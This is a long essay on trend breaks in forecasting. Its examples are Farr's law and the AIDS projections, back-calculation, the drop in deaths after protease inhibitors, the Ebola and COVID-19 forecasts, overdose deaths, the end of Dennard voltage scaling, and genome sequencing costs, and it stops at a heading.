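1. The fitted curve gives 21,978 cases for 1988, which is 1.137 times the 1987 figure.
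2. Multiplying 1.137 by 0.8647 gives 0.983, so 1989 has 21,978 × 0.983 = 21,604 cases. The ratio is now below 1, which means the epidemic has peaked.
3. Multiplying by 0.8647 again gives 0.850, and 18,363 cases in 1990. By 1995 the ratio is 0.41 and only 921 people fall ill.

The projections below for 1991 to 1994 continue the same arithmetic, and the diagnoses come from *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group, through December 1999*.

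| Year | Farr's law | Actual adult diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 21,978 | 35,447 |
| 1989 | 21,604 | 42,674 |
| 1990 | 18,363 | 48,634 |
| 1991 | 13,500 | 59,660 |
| 1992 | 8,600 | 78,530 |
| 1994 | 2,200 | 71,874 |

CDC changed its definition of AIDS in 1987 and 1993, which inflates the right-hand column but explains only a small part of the gap. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Incidence, Deaths, and Prevalence* adjusts for the 1993 change and still estimates that 62,200 people developed AIDS illnesses in 1995, 68 times the projection. Health departments had reported 513,486 cases by the end of that year, according to CDC's *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* (1995).

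The projection already looked too low when it was published. Its yearly figures add up to about 97,000 cases by the end of 1989, but The Globe and Mail reported that CDC had counted 121,645 through January 1990. (The yearly figures add up to only about 145,000 over the whole epidemic, so the total of 200,000 presumably included an allowance for cases the counts had missed.) The journal ran two critical editorials alongside the article, by researchers at CDC and the National Cancer Institute. Its editor explained that three eminent reviewers had urged publication and that only time would tell.

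### Why the bell curve failed

Nishiura recounts that critics pointed to a survey from the late 1980s, which implied that about five times as many Americans already had HIV as Bregman and Langmuir expected ever to develop AIDS. There was no cure, and most infected people would eventually become ill. For the projection to hold, some 800,000 of them would have had to stay well indefinitely. This information was available when Bregman and Langmuir made their forecast, but their method had no way to use it.

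Bregman and Langmuir had evidence that growth was slowing, which is much weaker than evidence of a peak. Suppose cases grow with the square of time, with 100 in the first year, 400 in the second, 900 in the third and 3,600 in the sixth. The ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's falls from 4 in the second year to 1.44 in the sixth, which means it is multiplied by about 0.77 a year on average. Farr's method extends that decline and puts the peak in year seven. But such a series never peaks, because the ratio approaches 1 without falling below it. American AIDS cases had grown in roughly this way in the 1980s, as researchers pointed out in 1989.

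The bell shape also depends on how the disease spreads. It is a fair approximation when people mix freely, fall ill soon after infection and then become immune or die. Without treatment, HIV typically took about ten years to progress to AIDS, though the delay varied widely. AIDS diagnoses in 1990 therefore came mostly from infections in the early and mid-1980s.

Suppose 1,000 people a year become infected for five years, and then nobody does. Each year's group stays well until the fifth year after infection, and then 100 of its members fall ill every year for ten years. The first 100 cases appear in year six. Cases rise to 500 a year by year ten, stay there through year fifteen and end after year nineteen. Between years six and ten, someone who looked only at cases would see a fast-growing epidemic, although transmission had already stopped.

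CDC's *HIV and AIDS*, a review of the epidemic's first two decades, reports that new infections in the United States peaked at 150,000 a year in the mid-1980s and were about 40,000 a year from 1992. So Bregman and Langmuir were right that the epidemic had turned, but they looked for the turn in AIDS cases instead of new infections.

### Back-calculation

Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail had proposed a better method in 1986. Back-calculation runs the example above in reverse, using the number of AIDS cases and the known spread of incubation times to work out how many people must have become infected in each earlier year. It then runs forward again to find how many of them will fall ill. The underlying equation is

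*A*(*t*) = ∫ *I*(*x*) *H*(*t* − *x*) d*x*

where *A*(*t*) is the number of AIDS cases at time *t*, *H*(*t* − *x*) is the number of people infected *x* years earlier, and *I*(*x*) is the share of infections that take *x* years to cause AIDS.

In 1989 Brookmeyer and Damiano projected the total number of American AIDS cases by the end of 1992. They projected 287,100 if all new infections had stopped in mid-1987, and 330,600 if infections had continued at a constant rate. These extreme differences in assumptions changed the result by only 15%, because most of the people who would fall ill by 1992 already had the virus. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* (Rothenberg, 1993) gives the provisional count as 284,840. The match slightly overstates the projection's accuracy, because the count included the broader 1987 definition of AIDS and the projection did not.

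Curve fitting could produce much worse forecasts than Farr's law. Rothenberg extended two simple curves from AIDS data that ended in 1984. A straight line gave 11,068 cases by the end of 1992, and an exponential gave 9.3 million. More careful extrapolations did reasonably well over a few years. Five that the government's auditors collected in 1989 put the total through 1991 at between 185,000 and 324,000 cases, and the reported figure was 230,941. Two back-calculations in the same collection gave a wider range, from 84,000 to 295,000. Estimates of infections and incubation times were still poor, and back-calculation improved as those estimates did.

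*Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S.* (Bloom and Glied, 1992) found that both back-calculation and extrapolation had projected too many cases, often by a lot. It found no sign that AZT, the first AIDS drug, was responsible. The main reason was that new infections among gay men had dropped steeply from 1983–85, as many changed their sexual behaviour. The delay between infection and AIDS, which makes back-calculation's forecasts stable, also made the method slow to detect this drop. Commenting on work by Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell, the statisticians John Carlin and Andrew Gelman noted that hardly anyone develops AIDS within a year or two of infection. Infections could therefore jump without visibly changing the case counts.

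By 1991 the estimates were good enough for Brookmeyer to predict that AIDS cases would level off and stay on a plateau until 1995. Brookmeyer could foresee this because the infections that would lead to those cases had already happened. After adjusting for the change in the definition of AIDS, CDC estimated that AIDS illnesses rose by 8% in total from 1992 to 1994, and it found a rise of only 2% in 1995, after a decade in which they had sometimes doubled in a year.

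### The fall in AIDS deaths, 1996 to 1998

American AIDS deaths had risen every year since the epidemic began. By 1995 the rise had almost stopped, as the drop in infections a decade earlier worked its way through. Then deaths collapsed. CancerNetwork's *Rate of Decline in AIDS Deaths Falls by More Than Half* gives CDC's figures:

| Year | AIDS deaths | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 49,351 | |
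| 1996 | 36,792 | −25% |
| 1997 | 21,222 | −42% |
| 1998 | 17,047 | −20% |

The age-adjusted death rate from HIV fell from 15.6 per 100,000 people in 1995 to 5.9 in 1997, according to CDC's *AIDS Falls from Top Ten Causes of Death* (1998). The 47% drop in 1997 alone was unprecedented.

The main cause was combination therapy. HIV makes many errors when it copies itself, so in a patient who takes a single drug, mutants that resist it soon take over. Resistance to three drugs at once requires several mutations in the same virus, which is far less likely. Protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme the virus needs to mature, made such combinations powerful. The first went on sale in December 1995 and two more followed in March 1996. Palella and colleagues followed 1,255 patients with badly damaged immune systems at nine clinics (*Declining morbidity and mortality among patients*, 1998). The patients'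 death rate fell from 29.4 per 100 patients a year in 1995 to 8.8 in the spring of 1997.

New HIV infections stayed at about 40,000 a year despite treatment. With fewer deaths, the number of Americans living with HIV kept rising.

Extrapolating the new 42% annual decline in deaths would also have been a mistake, as it would have forecast about 12,300 deaths for 1998, 28% fewer than occurred. CDC's *New data show continued decline in AIDS deaths* (1999) attributed the slower decline to resistant virus, the difficulty of keeping to the treatment, and how many of the people who knew they had HIV and could benefit were already taking the drugs, which was most of them. The break is best described as a large level shift spread over about three years.

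### What the trials showed by February 1996

Nobody could have forecast the fall with any confidence before 1996, because nobody had shown that the new drugs kept patients alive. Researchers presented the first good evidence at a conference in Washington that ended on 1 February 1996. *Protease Inhibitors Conference Highlights from days 3 & 4* (1996), by the patients' advocacy group NATAP, gives details of two trials.

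In the larger of two trials, 1,090 patients with advanced disease added either the protease inhibitor ritonavir or a placebo to their existing drugs. Over about six months, 26 of the 543 patients on ritonavir died (4.8%), against 46 of the 547 on placebo (8.4%). In the ritonavir group, 15.7% developed a new AIDS illness or died, compared with 33.1% in the placebo group. The other trial combined a different protease inhibitor, indinavir, with two older drugs. It had enrolled 97 patients, and six of the seven with 24-week results had no detectable virus.

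A forecaster could have used these results to estimate a range. If the drugs cut the risk of death by 43%, as ritonavir did, and everyone with AIDS took them, annual deaths would fall from about 50,000 to 28,500. If only half took them, deaths would fall to about 39,000. The actual totals were 36,792 in 1996 and 21,222 in 1997. The trials therefore supported a forecast of a large fall within two years, but deaths fell even further than this range. Most patients in the ritonavir trial had added one new drug to one or two old ones, to which their virus may already have been resistant. The patients who took three effective drugs did better, but there were only seven of them.

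The main uncertainty was how long the benefit would last. AZT had also prolonged lives at first, but its effect wore off. In the ritonavir trial, the average reduction in the amount of virus in patients' blood shrank by more than half between the second and sixteenth weeks. NATAP's writer knew all this and was "cautiously optimistic". A forecast that deaths would fall in 1996 and rebound in 1998 would have been defensible.

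Viatical companies had to judge sooner how long patients would live. They bought life insurance policies from people with AIDS, paying perhaps 75% of the face value to someone with a year to live and collecting the full amount at death. Before premiums, that purchase returns 33% if the patient dies after one year, but only about 6% a year if the patient lives five years, and the additional premiums reduce the return further. In July 1996 one such company, Dignity Partners, stopped buying AIDS patients' policies. Its shares had lost 77% since the new drugs appeared, according to the Roanoke Times' *AIDS Drug May Harm Insurance Companies Could Pay Less for Policies* (1996).

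CDC had no national figures showing a fall in AIDS deaths until early 1997, when it reported 13% fewer in the first half of 1996 than in the same period of 1995. Even then, CDC said in *1996 HIV/AIDS Trends Provide Evidence of Success in HIV Prevention and Treatment* that it was too soon to judge the effect of protease inhibitors. That caution was proper for a statistical agency, but it meant that the trial results signaled the change about a year earlier than the death counts did.

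### Ebola: a forecast with an "if"

In September 2014, with Ebola spreading fast in West Africa, CDC published one of the decade's best-known epidemic forecasts. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) modelled Liberia and Sierra Leone using data gathered in August. According to CDC's *Questions and Answers*, the model projected that without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correction for unreported cases.

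The forecast started from about 8,000 reported cases on 30 September. Reaching 550,000 in 112 days would take about six doublings, or one every 18 days. The correction multiplied all these case counts by about 2.5.

Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported roughly 19,000 Ebola cases by late January 2015, so the forecast of 550,000 was about 29 times too high. The whole epidemic, which also struck Guinea and lasted into 2016, produced about 28,600 reported cases. People often compare that total with the forecast of 1.4 million, but this comparison is less fair because the 1.4 million includes unreported cases.

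CDC replied that it had never expected 1.4 million cases. It wrote in *Questions and Answers* (2015) that the earlier figures "looked at what could happen if nothing were done", and a great deal had since been done, including new treatment units, home-care kits and community education. Medical News Today had reported in September that CDC intended the estimates as "a warning and a call to action". Meltzer and colleagues had also modelled a scenario close to the actual outcome, in which the epidemic would nearly be over by the same January date if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone.

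The reply is partly fair. A conditional forecast is not wrong just because its condition fails, and anyone who quotes the 1.4 million without the condition misreports it. But two facts suggest that the forecast was inaccurate even before the world responded to it. First, it was too high almost immediately. At the end of September the two countries had reported about 6,300 cases, so even the one-week projection of 8,000 was more than a quarter too high. Second, new cases in Liberia peaked around the time of publication, before most of the promised foreign help had arrived. The treatment units that the American military built there opened late and, as The New York Times reported in April 2015, had treated only 28 Ebola patients. Liberians had already begun to keep away from the sick and to accept safe burials, with the help of local health workers and aid groups. People are likely to change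 their behaviour when their neighbours are dying, so a forecast that assumes they won't is of little use to a reader who wants to know what will happen.

*Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola*, from 2014, projected that the epidemic would worsen and not peak by the end of the year. It concluded that better contact tracing and infection control would reduce cases but not halt the epidemic. But the epidemic in Liberia was nearly over by January 2015, without any new drug.

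### COVID-19: the bell curve returns

Farr's law reappeared in the spring of 2020 in a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, which White House officials cited. The model's first version fitted a symmetrical bell curve to daily deaths, a choice that *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* traces to Farr. The curve had roughly matched the outbreak in Wuhan, which ended under an exceptionally strict lockdown. In Spain and other places with looser or later restrictions, deaths levelled off at their peak and then declined slowly. In early April IHME projected about 60,000 American deaths by 4 August, but more than 150,000 people had died by then.

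*COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* applied that law to the whole world and projected a marked decline in cases and deaths by 10 June 2020. On 7 June, countries reported more than 136,000 new cases to the World Health Organization, the most in a single day until then.

Behaviour explains much of the flat top. Suppose a round of infection takes five days, and *R* is the average number of people each case infects. If *R* is 1.2, daily cases nearly triple in four weeks. If it is 0.9, they fall by almost half. Two forecasters who disagree only about whether people will see a quarter fewer friends and colleagues will therefore differ fivefold after four weeks. People also stay at home when hospitals fill and go out again when they empty, which pulls *R* back towards 1 and can hold cases on a plateau for weeks. A curve fitted to past cases reflects people's earlier reactions but doesn't show what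 the next one will be, much as the equations that Lucas criticised reflected people's reactions to an old policy.

### How the COVID-19 forecasts performed

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and CDC set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect such forecasts before the outcomes were known. Teams submitted predictions every week in a common format. By May 2022 the Hub held over 92 million individual predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each forecast assigned probabilities to a range of outcomes, so evaluators could check both how close a team came and whether it had overstated or understated its uncertainty. The Hub also combined the models' forecasts into an ensemble, usually by taking their median.

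In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated forecasts of weekly US deaths, nationally and by state, from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared 27 models whose teams had submitted forecasts regularly with a naive baseline, which assumes that weekly deaths will stay at their latest level and bases its margin of error on past changes. About two-thirds of the models beat the baseline. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from many models, was the most consistently accurate. Errors were three to five times as large at twenty weeks as at one week.

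Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because they follow infections by about three weeks, so this week's cases help predict deaths later in the month. Back-calculation for AIDS relied on the same principle, with a delay of years rather than weeks. There is much less early warning of cases, which were what hospitals and governments most wanted to know about in advance.

Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between August 2020 and December 2021. They sorted the weeks into phases by whether the epidemic was growing, shrinking or near a turn. Most models beat the naive baseline overall, and the ensembles did best, but accuracy was worst when cases were rising or falling quickly. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron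 waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the ranges meant to contain 95% of them.

This last figure is the most damaging, because the forecasters could have expressed their uncertainty honestly by giving a wide range. They had bad luck with timing, but they also thought they knew far more than they did, and they were most overconfident in the weeks when a warning would have been most useful. Combining the models in an ensemble does not fix this, because if every model misses the start of a wave, their median will miss it too.

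### Variants

New variants broke the trend in case counts in another way, by starting a second epidemic that was counted together with the first. Suppose an old variant causes 10,000 cases a week and that number falls by 10% each week, while a new variant causes 100 and that number doubles each week.

| Week | Old variant | New variant | Total | New variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 1% |
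| 2 | 8,100 | 400 | 8,500 | 5% |
| 3 | 7,290 | 800 | 8,090 | 10% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 1,600 | 8,161 | 20% |
| 6 | 5,314 | 6,400 | 11,714 | 55% |
| 8 | 4,305 | 25,600 | 29,905 | 86% |

The total falls for three weeks, and a curve fitted to it predicts further decline, but by week eight cases are at three times their starting level. The last column shows the break, which can't be seen in the total, and laboratories can estimate that column's values by sequencing samples of the virus. The break in world population growth after 1960 was similarly hidden in the total.

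Modellers who used the sequencing data could forecast further ahead. In January 2021 CDC researchers forecast that the Alpha variant, then rare in the United States, would become dominant in March, and it did so at about the end of that month. Total cases were harder to forecast because they also depended on vaccination and on how people behaved. This kind of forecast also requires that somebody has already sequenced the variant. Scientists in southern Africa reported Omicron in late November 2021, so no case forecast from early November could have included it, though a forecaster could have widened the margin of error to allow for a new variant.

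### Thirty-eight years of overdose deaths

Drug overdose deaths followed a smoother curve than any of these diseases, although they do not spread by infection in the ordinary sense. Hawre Jalal and colleagues examined 599,255 accidental drug deaths in the United States from 1979 to 2016. They reported in *Science* in 2018 that the death rate had grown exponentially throughout, doubling about every nine years.

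No single drug's death toll had grown that way. Deaths from cocaine, prescription painkillers, heroin and then fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about fifty times as strong as heroin, had each risen at different times, in different places and among people of different ages. Yet the total stayed close to one curve. Jalal and colleagues suggested that deeper forces might explain this, such as cheaper and more efficient drug supply and growing despair and isolation. The regularity may also have been partly coincidence. Without an agreed mechanism, no one could tell from the curve what would end the trend.

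The table starts with the 63,632 overdose deaths in 2016 and projects growth at that rate. Its figures include suicides and deaths of unknown intent as well as accidents, while Jalal and colleagues counted accidents alone, so it is only a rough test of their curve.

| Year | Exponential | Actual (CDC) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 68,700 | 70,200 | −2% |
| 2018 | 74,200 | 67,400 | +10% |
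| 2019 | 80,200 | 70,600 | +14% |
| 2020 | 86,600 | 91,800 | −6% |
| 2021 | 93,500 | 106,700 | −12% |
| 2022 | 101,000 | 107,900 | −6% |
| 2023 | 109,100 | 105,000 | +4% |
| 2024 | 117,800 | 79,400 | +48% |

Overdose deaths fell in 2018 for the first time in decades, and by 2019 they were well below the exponential curve. A claim then that the trend had broken would have been wrong within a year. Jalal and Donald Burke later attributed much of the 2018 drop to a decline in carfentanil, an extremely potent relative of fentanyl that had spread in Ohio and a few other states. Then fentanyl spread west, the pandemic isolated people and cut them off from treatment, and deaths rose above the curve. In 2023, seven years after the last data used to fit it, the curve was within 4% of the actual number of deaths. Deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024.

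Forecasters did not foresee the fall in opioid overdose deaths. In February 2022 the Stanford–Lancet Commission on the opioid crisis projected about 1.2 million such deaths in the United States between 2020 and 2029 if nothing changed, or about 120,000 a year. This was another conditional scenario meant to prompt action. Governments did act, but deaths fell much faster than advocates of the new measures had promised.

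The way the CDC reports deaths also delayed recognition of the decline in overdose deaths. Its monthly figures appear about four months late and give totals for the preceding twelve months. If deaths suddenly drop by 25%, the twelve-month total falls by only about 2% a month and takes a year to show the full change. Deaths began to fall around mid-2023, and the decline became national news in September 2024.

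### Why overdose deaths fell

Researchers still disagree about why overdose deaths fell. Some credit public health measures. Naloxone, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale without a prescription in the United States in September 2023, and Congress had made it easier for doctors to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction. These measures surely saved lives, but they spread gradually, so they don't easily explain a sudden fall. Canada's opioid deaths also dropped by 17% in 2024, even though Canadians had been able to get naloxone without a prescription since 2016.

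In January 2026 Kasey Vangelov and colleagues argued in *Science* that the illicit fentanyl trade had suffered a supply shock, possibly because the Chinese government had acted against sellers of the chemicals used to make the drug. The US Drug Enforcement Administration found that fentanyl powder averaged about 11% purity in 2024, down from about 19.5% in 2023, and that five in ten seized pills contained a potentially lethal dose, down from seven in ten. Users on online forums complained of a drought. A shortage at the source would also explain why deaths fell in two countries at once. It is unclear how much weaker drugs reduce deaths, since users can take more of them. The evidence for a Chinese crackdown is also mostly circumstantial.

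A last explanation, close to Farr's, is that fentanyl killed so many of the people most at risk, and frightened so many others away, that fewer were left to die. This fits the geography, because deaths started falling earlier in many eastern states, where fentanyl had arrived first, than in the West. But if two million Americans used fentanyl regularly, 75,000 deaths a year would remove fewer than 4% of them, which on its own could hardly cut deaths by a quarter in a single year. For this explanation to account for the fall, the number of new users would also have to have dropped sharply, or deaths would have to have been concentrated in a small group at very high risk.

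If a shortage caused the fall in overdose deaths, traffickers may find other suppliers and deaths could rise again, as they did after 2018. If deaths fell because fewer people are at risk, the fall should last. CDC provisionally estimated about 73,000 deaths in the twelve months to August 2025, 21% fewer than in the previous twelve months. Deaths therefore did not rebound quickly, but either cause could explain this.

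## Processor speed and the end of voltage scaling around 2004

Engineers knew what made processors faster, while researchers still disagree about why overdose deaths kept following the same curve. Engineers had published the scaling rules thirty years before the trend broke, and anyone could use them to calculate what would happen if one input stopped changing.

A processor is a piece of silicon holding millions or billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A clock signal coordinates them, and each step of a calculation has to finish before the next tick. A 1-gigahertz (GHz) clock ticks a billion times a second. The chip maker Intel introduced a 5-megahertz (0.005 GHz) processor in 1979 and had reached 3.8 GHz by late 2004, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. That is a 760-fold increase in 25 years, or about 30% a year.

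Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Many people used the name for the growth in processor speed. For decades the difference hardly mattered, because shrinking the transistors made them faster and let more of them fit on a chip.

### One generation of shrinking

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) worked out rules for making a transistor smaller without changing how it behaves. If engineers reduce its dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, the electric field inside it stays the same. Chip makers typically shrank lengths to 0.7 of their previous value every two or three years.

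The power that a chip uses for switching is proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*. Here *C* is the capacitance (the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock speed. One generation then works like this:

1. Each transistor is 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide, so it takes up 0.49 of the area and about twice as many fit.
2. Its capacitance falls to 0.7.
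3. It switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast.
4. The voltage falls to 0.7, so *V*² falls to 0.49.
5. Power per transistor is 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49. With twice as many transistors using half as much power each, every square centimetre gives off the same heat as before.

Borkar's *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999) does this calculation and repeats it with the voltage held fixed. The table adds a case with both voltage and clock speed fixed.

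| After one generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per area | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Real chips never followed these rules exactly. The best account of what they did is in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a 15-year outlook that the world's chip industry compiled jointly. Its *System Drivers* (2001) reports that clock speeds had doubled each generation instead of rising 1.4 times. Smaller transistors accounted for a factor of 1.4, and designers gained the other 1.4 by dividing each calculation into shorter steps, so that fewer switches had to act in sequence between clock ticks. Voltage had fallen only to about 0.85 of its previous value each generation. Putting those figures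 into the formula gives 1.43 × 0.85² × 2, or about 2.1, so heat per area was roughly doubling each generation even as voltage fell. Borkar noted that chips with 0.6-micron features, current in the mid-1990s, had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. The supply voltage has to be well above that threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops.

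Borkar's projection starts with a threshold voltage of 450 millivolts and lowers it by 15% each generation, so the first reduction is about 67 millivolts. In a chip running at 100°C, leakage rises tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold falls, so this reduction multiplies leakage by 10^0.67, or 4.7, close to the factor of 5 that Borkar used. Leakage grows exponentially because of the electrons' heat energy, which does not shrink along with the transistor. Even at room temperature, a conventional transistor needs about 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, however well engineers design it.

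Borkar estimated that leakage power for a whole chip would also grow about fivefold a generation. Suppose a chip uses 100 watts for switching and leaks 1 watt. If switching power stays the same, leakage grows to 5 watts, then 25, then 125, rising from about 1% of total power to more than half in three generations, or six to nine years. *Getting Gigascale Chips* (ACM Queue, October 2003) put leakage close to 50% of total power, the practical limit beyond which cutting the supply voltage further no longer made sense.

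The voltage then settled at around 1 volt. If clock speeds had kept rising, each new generation would have produced about twice as much heat per square centimetre as the last.

### More transistors at the same speed

Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors and lowering their voltage together. Raising clock speeds without extra heat required both changes, but fitting more transistors on a chip required only smaller transistors. When voltage scaling ended around 2004, clock speeds stopped rising at their earlier rate, while transistor counts kept growing.

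Heat was still a problem, since power per unit area rises by a factor of 1.4 each generation even at a fixed clock speed. Designers dealt with it by leaving parts of the chip idle, using new materials and transistor shapes that leaked less, and dividing the work among several processors, or cores, on one chip. ITRS gives the example of two cores that each run at half the speed and half the voltage of a single one. Each uses ½² × ½, or an eighth, of the power, so together they do the same work with a quarter of the power. The reduction comes mostly from lowering the voltage, which was already getting hard to do, and it depends on programmers being able to split the work in two.

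Intel's main desktop processor of 2004 had 125 million transistors. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip of the kind behind the growth of AI training compute, has 80 billion, or 640 times as many. That is a doubling every 1.9 years, although the H100 is also about seven times as large. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 2.8 years, so Moore's law slowed but did not stop. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rules the extra transistors would eventually have melted the chip. That would be true if all of them had kept switching at ever higher speeds, but designers gave that up.

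### Warnings and projections, 1999 to 2001

In 1999, Borkar, who directed circuit research at Intel, projected how much power processors would use if existing trends continued. With each generation, clock speeds would double, chips would grow 25% larger, and voltage would fall to 0.7 of its previous value. Even with the falling voltage, a processor's power consumption would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010. If voltage stopped falling, it could reach 10,000 watts.

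This was a clear warning that something had to change, but not a forecast that clock speeds would stall. Borkar proposed limiting the size of the chip and continuing to lower the voltage, while accepting more leakage. With a chip 15 millimetres across, power would stay at around 100 watts. This plan relied on further voltage reductions, which were about to end.

Two years later, 839 experts contributed to the industry's roadmap. The table compares the clock speeds projected in ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) with the fastest desktop processor Intel had released by the end of each year. From 2010, the actual figures include the short bursts of extra speed that newer chips allow.

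| Year | Roadmap (GHz) | Actual (GHz) | Error of the roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2.3 | 3.1 | −24% |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 3.8 | +5% |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 3.8 | +77% |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 3.9 | +197% |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 4.0 | +384% |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 4.4 | +553% |

Like the doomsday equation, the roadmap's forecasts were at first too low. It projected that clock speeds would grow by 32% a year to 2005 and by only 17% a year from then to 2016, because its engineers expected designers to run out of ways to shorten the steps of a calculation. Below a certain length, a step is too short to add two numbers or fetch one from nearby memory. The industry therefore predicted that growth would slow, and got the date almost right, but it had the wrong cause in mind and so expected the growth from smaller transistors to continue.

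The projection also depended on the supply voltage falling from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016. Desktop processors still run at about 1 volt or more at full speed. At a given clock speed, a chip at 1.1 volts uses (1.1/0.4)², or about 7.6, times as much power as the same chip at 0.4 volts. The roadmap's own chapter on processors included a warning that, by the end of the period, chips built with existing techniques would use more than 20 times as much power as their packaging could handle.

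In the roadmap's defence, its figures were partly targets. The introduction says they were set "in the spirit of a challenge" and warns that treating every number as "on the road to sure implementation" would be a serious mistake. Entries with no known workable manufacturing method appeared in red, and the engineers called the point where these became numerous the "Red Brick Wall", which they thought the industry might reach as early as 2003. But the foreword also says that the roadmap "predicts the main trends", and a company planning its products in 2001 had no better public forecast.

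### Intel abandons 4 gigahertz

In May 2004 Intel scrapped Tejas, the planned successor to its current Pentium 4. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and to trouble making fast chips with the new 90-nanometre process. Intel moved its engineers to dual-core designs, which it now planned to launch 12 to 18 months early.

In October 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips* (London, 2004) called this the end of a 30-year strategy for improving computer performance. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, apologised in front of 4,000 people at a conference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*. Jeff Austin, an Intel marketing manager, told the site, "It was not that we couldn't get there." The problem was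 that extra speed now required too much power.

Barrett also insisted that the industry had not reached the limit of Moore's law. He was right about transistors, but *Intel CEO* (Pallatto, 2004) reported his claim with the looser definition of the law, in which processing power doubles every 18 months, so readers could easily have concluded that little had changed. The Register (2004) expected Intel to pass 4 gigahertz in 2006, which would have made the cancellation a short delay, but Intel did not sell a processor with a standard speed of 4 gigahertz until 2014.

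Clock speeds have risen slowly since then. In 2024 Intel released a desktop chip that reaches 6.2 gigahertz in bursts, though its standard speed is 3.2 gigahertz, slower than the fastest Pentium 4. Measured by peak speed, clock speed grew by about 2.5% a year over two decades. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate of 30% a year, it would have passed 750 gigahertz. Peaks of 5 to 6 gigahertz are still typical in 2026, below what the roadmap projected for 2007.

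### The cost of sequencing a genome

While processor speeds were levelling off, the cost of sequencing a genome was about to start falling faster. Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA, about three billion of them in a human. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), an American government agency, has tracked the cost at the laboratories it funds since 2001. The figures below come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The middle column shows what the cost would have been if it had kept falling at 35% a year, its average rate from September 2001 to October 2007.

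| Date | Old trend extended | Actual cost | Old trend too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | | $95.3 million | |
| October 2007 | | $7.1 million | |
| October 2008 | $4.7 million | $343,000 | 14 |
| October 2009 | $3.0 million | $70,000 | 43 |
| October 2011 | $1.3 million | $7,700 | 168 |
| October 2015 | $237,000 | $1,250 | 190 |
| May 2022 | $14,000 | roughly $500 | about 29 |

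From 2007 to 2011 the cost of sequencing a genome halved about every five months, whereas before it had halved every 20 months. From 2011 to 2015 it fell at close to the old rate, and after that more slowly. The break was therefore a very large one-time drop spread over four years, not a lasting change in the rate of decline. Someone who extended the 2007–11 decline would have expected a genome to cost about a cent by 2019.

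The cause was a switch to a new kind of DNA sequencing machine. The older method, Sanger sequencing, sorts copied fragments of DNA by length in thin tubes and reads 500 to 600 letters from each. The newer machines fix huge numbers of fragments to a surface and read them all at once, recording a signal as each letter is added. They read only 75 to 150 letters per fragment, but they read so many fragments that each letter costs far less.

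NHGRI dates the break to January 2008, when its laboratories switched to the new machines. That date partly reflects how the agency kept its accounts. Every figure up to October 2007 covers only the old method and every later figure only the new one, although the first of the new machines had gone on sale in 2005. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that NHGRI often collected data on new machines before laboratories used them in production. People inside the programme could therefore anticipate the change before it appeared in the published curve.

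The agency also changed how much sequencing it counted as one genome. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so from April 2008 it assumed that laboratories would read each position 30 times on average instead of 6. This made the fall in cost look smaller. The cost of reading a million letters dropped 104-fold in the year to October 2008, from $397 to $3.81, but the cost per genome dropped only 21-fold. However, the later figures assume that scientists can line up the fragments against an existing human genome, which is easier than assembling one from scratch.

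### Who foresaw the fall in sequencing costs

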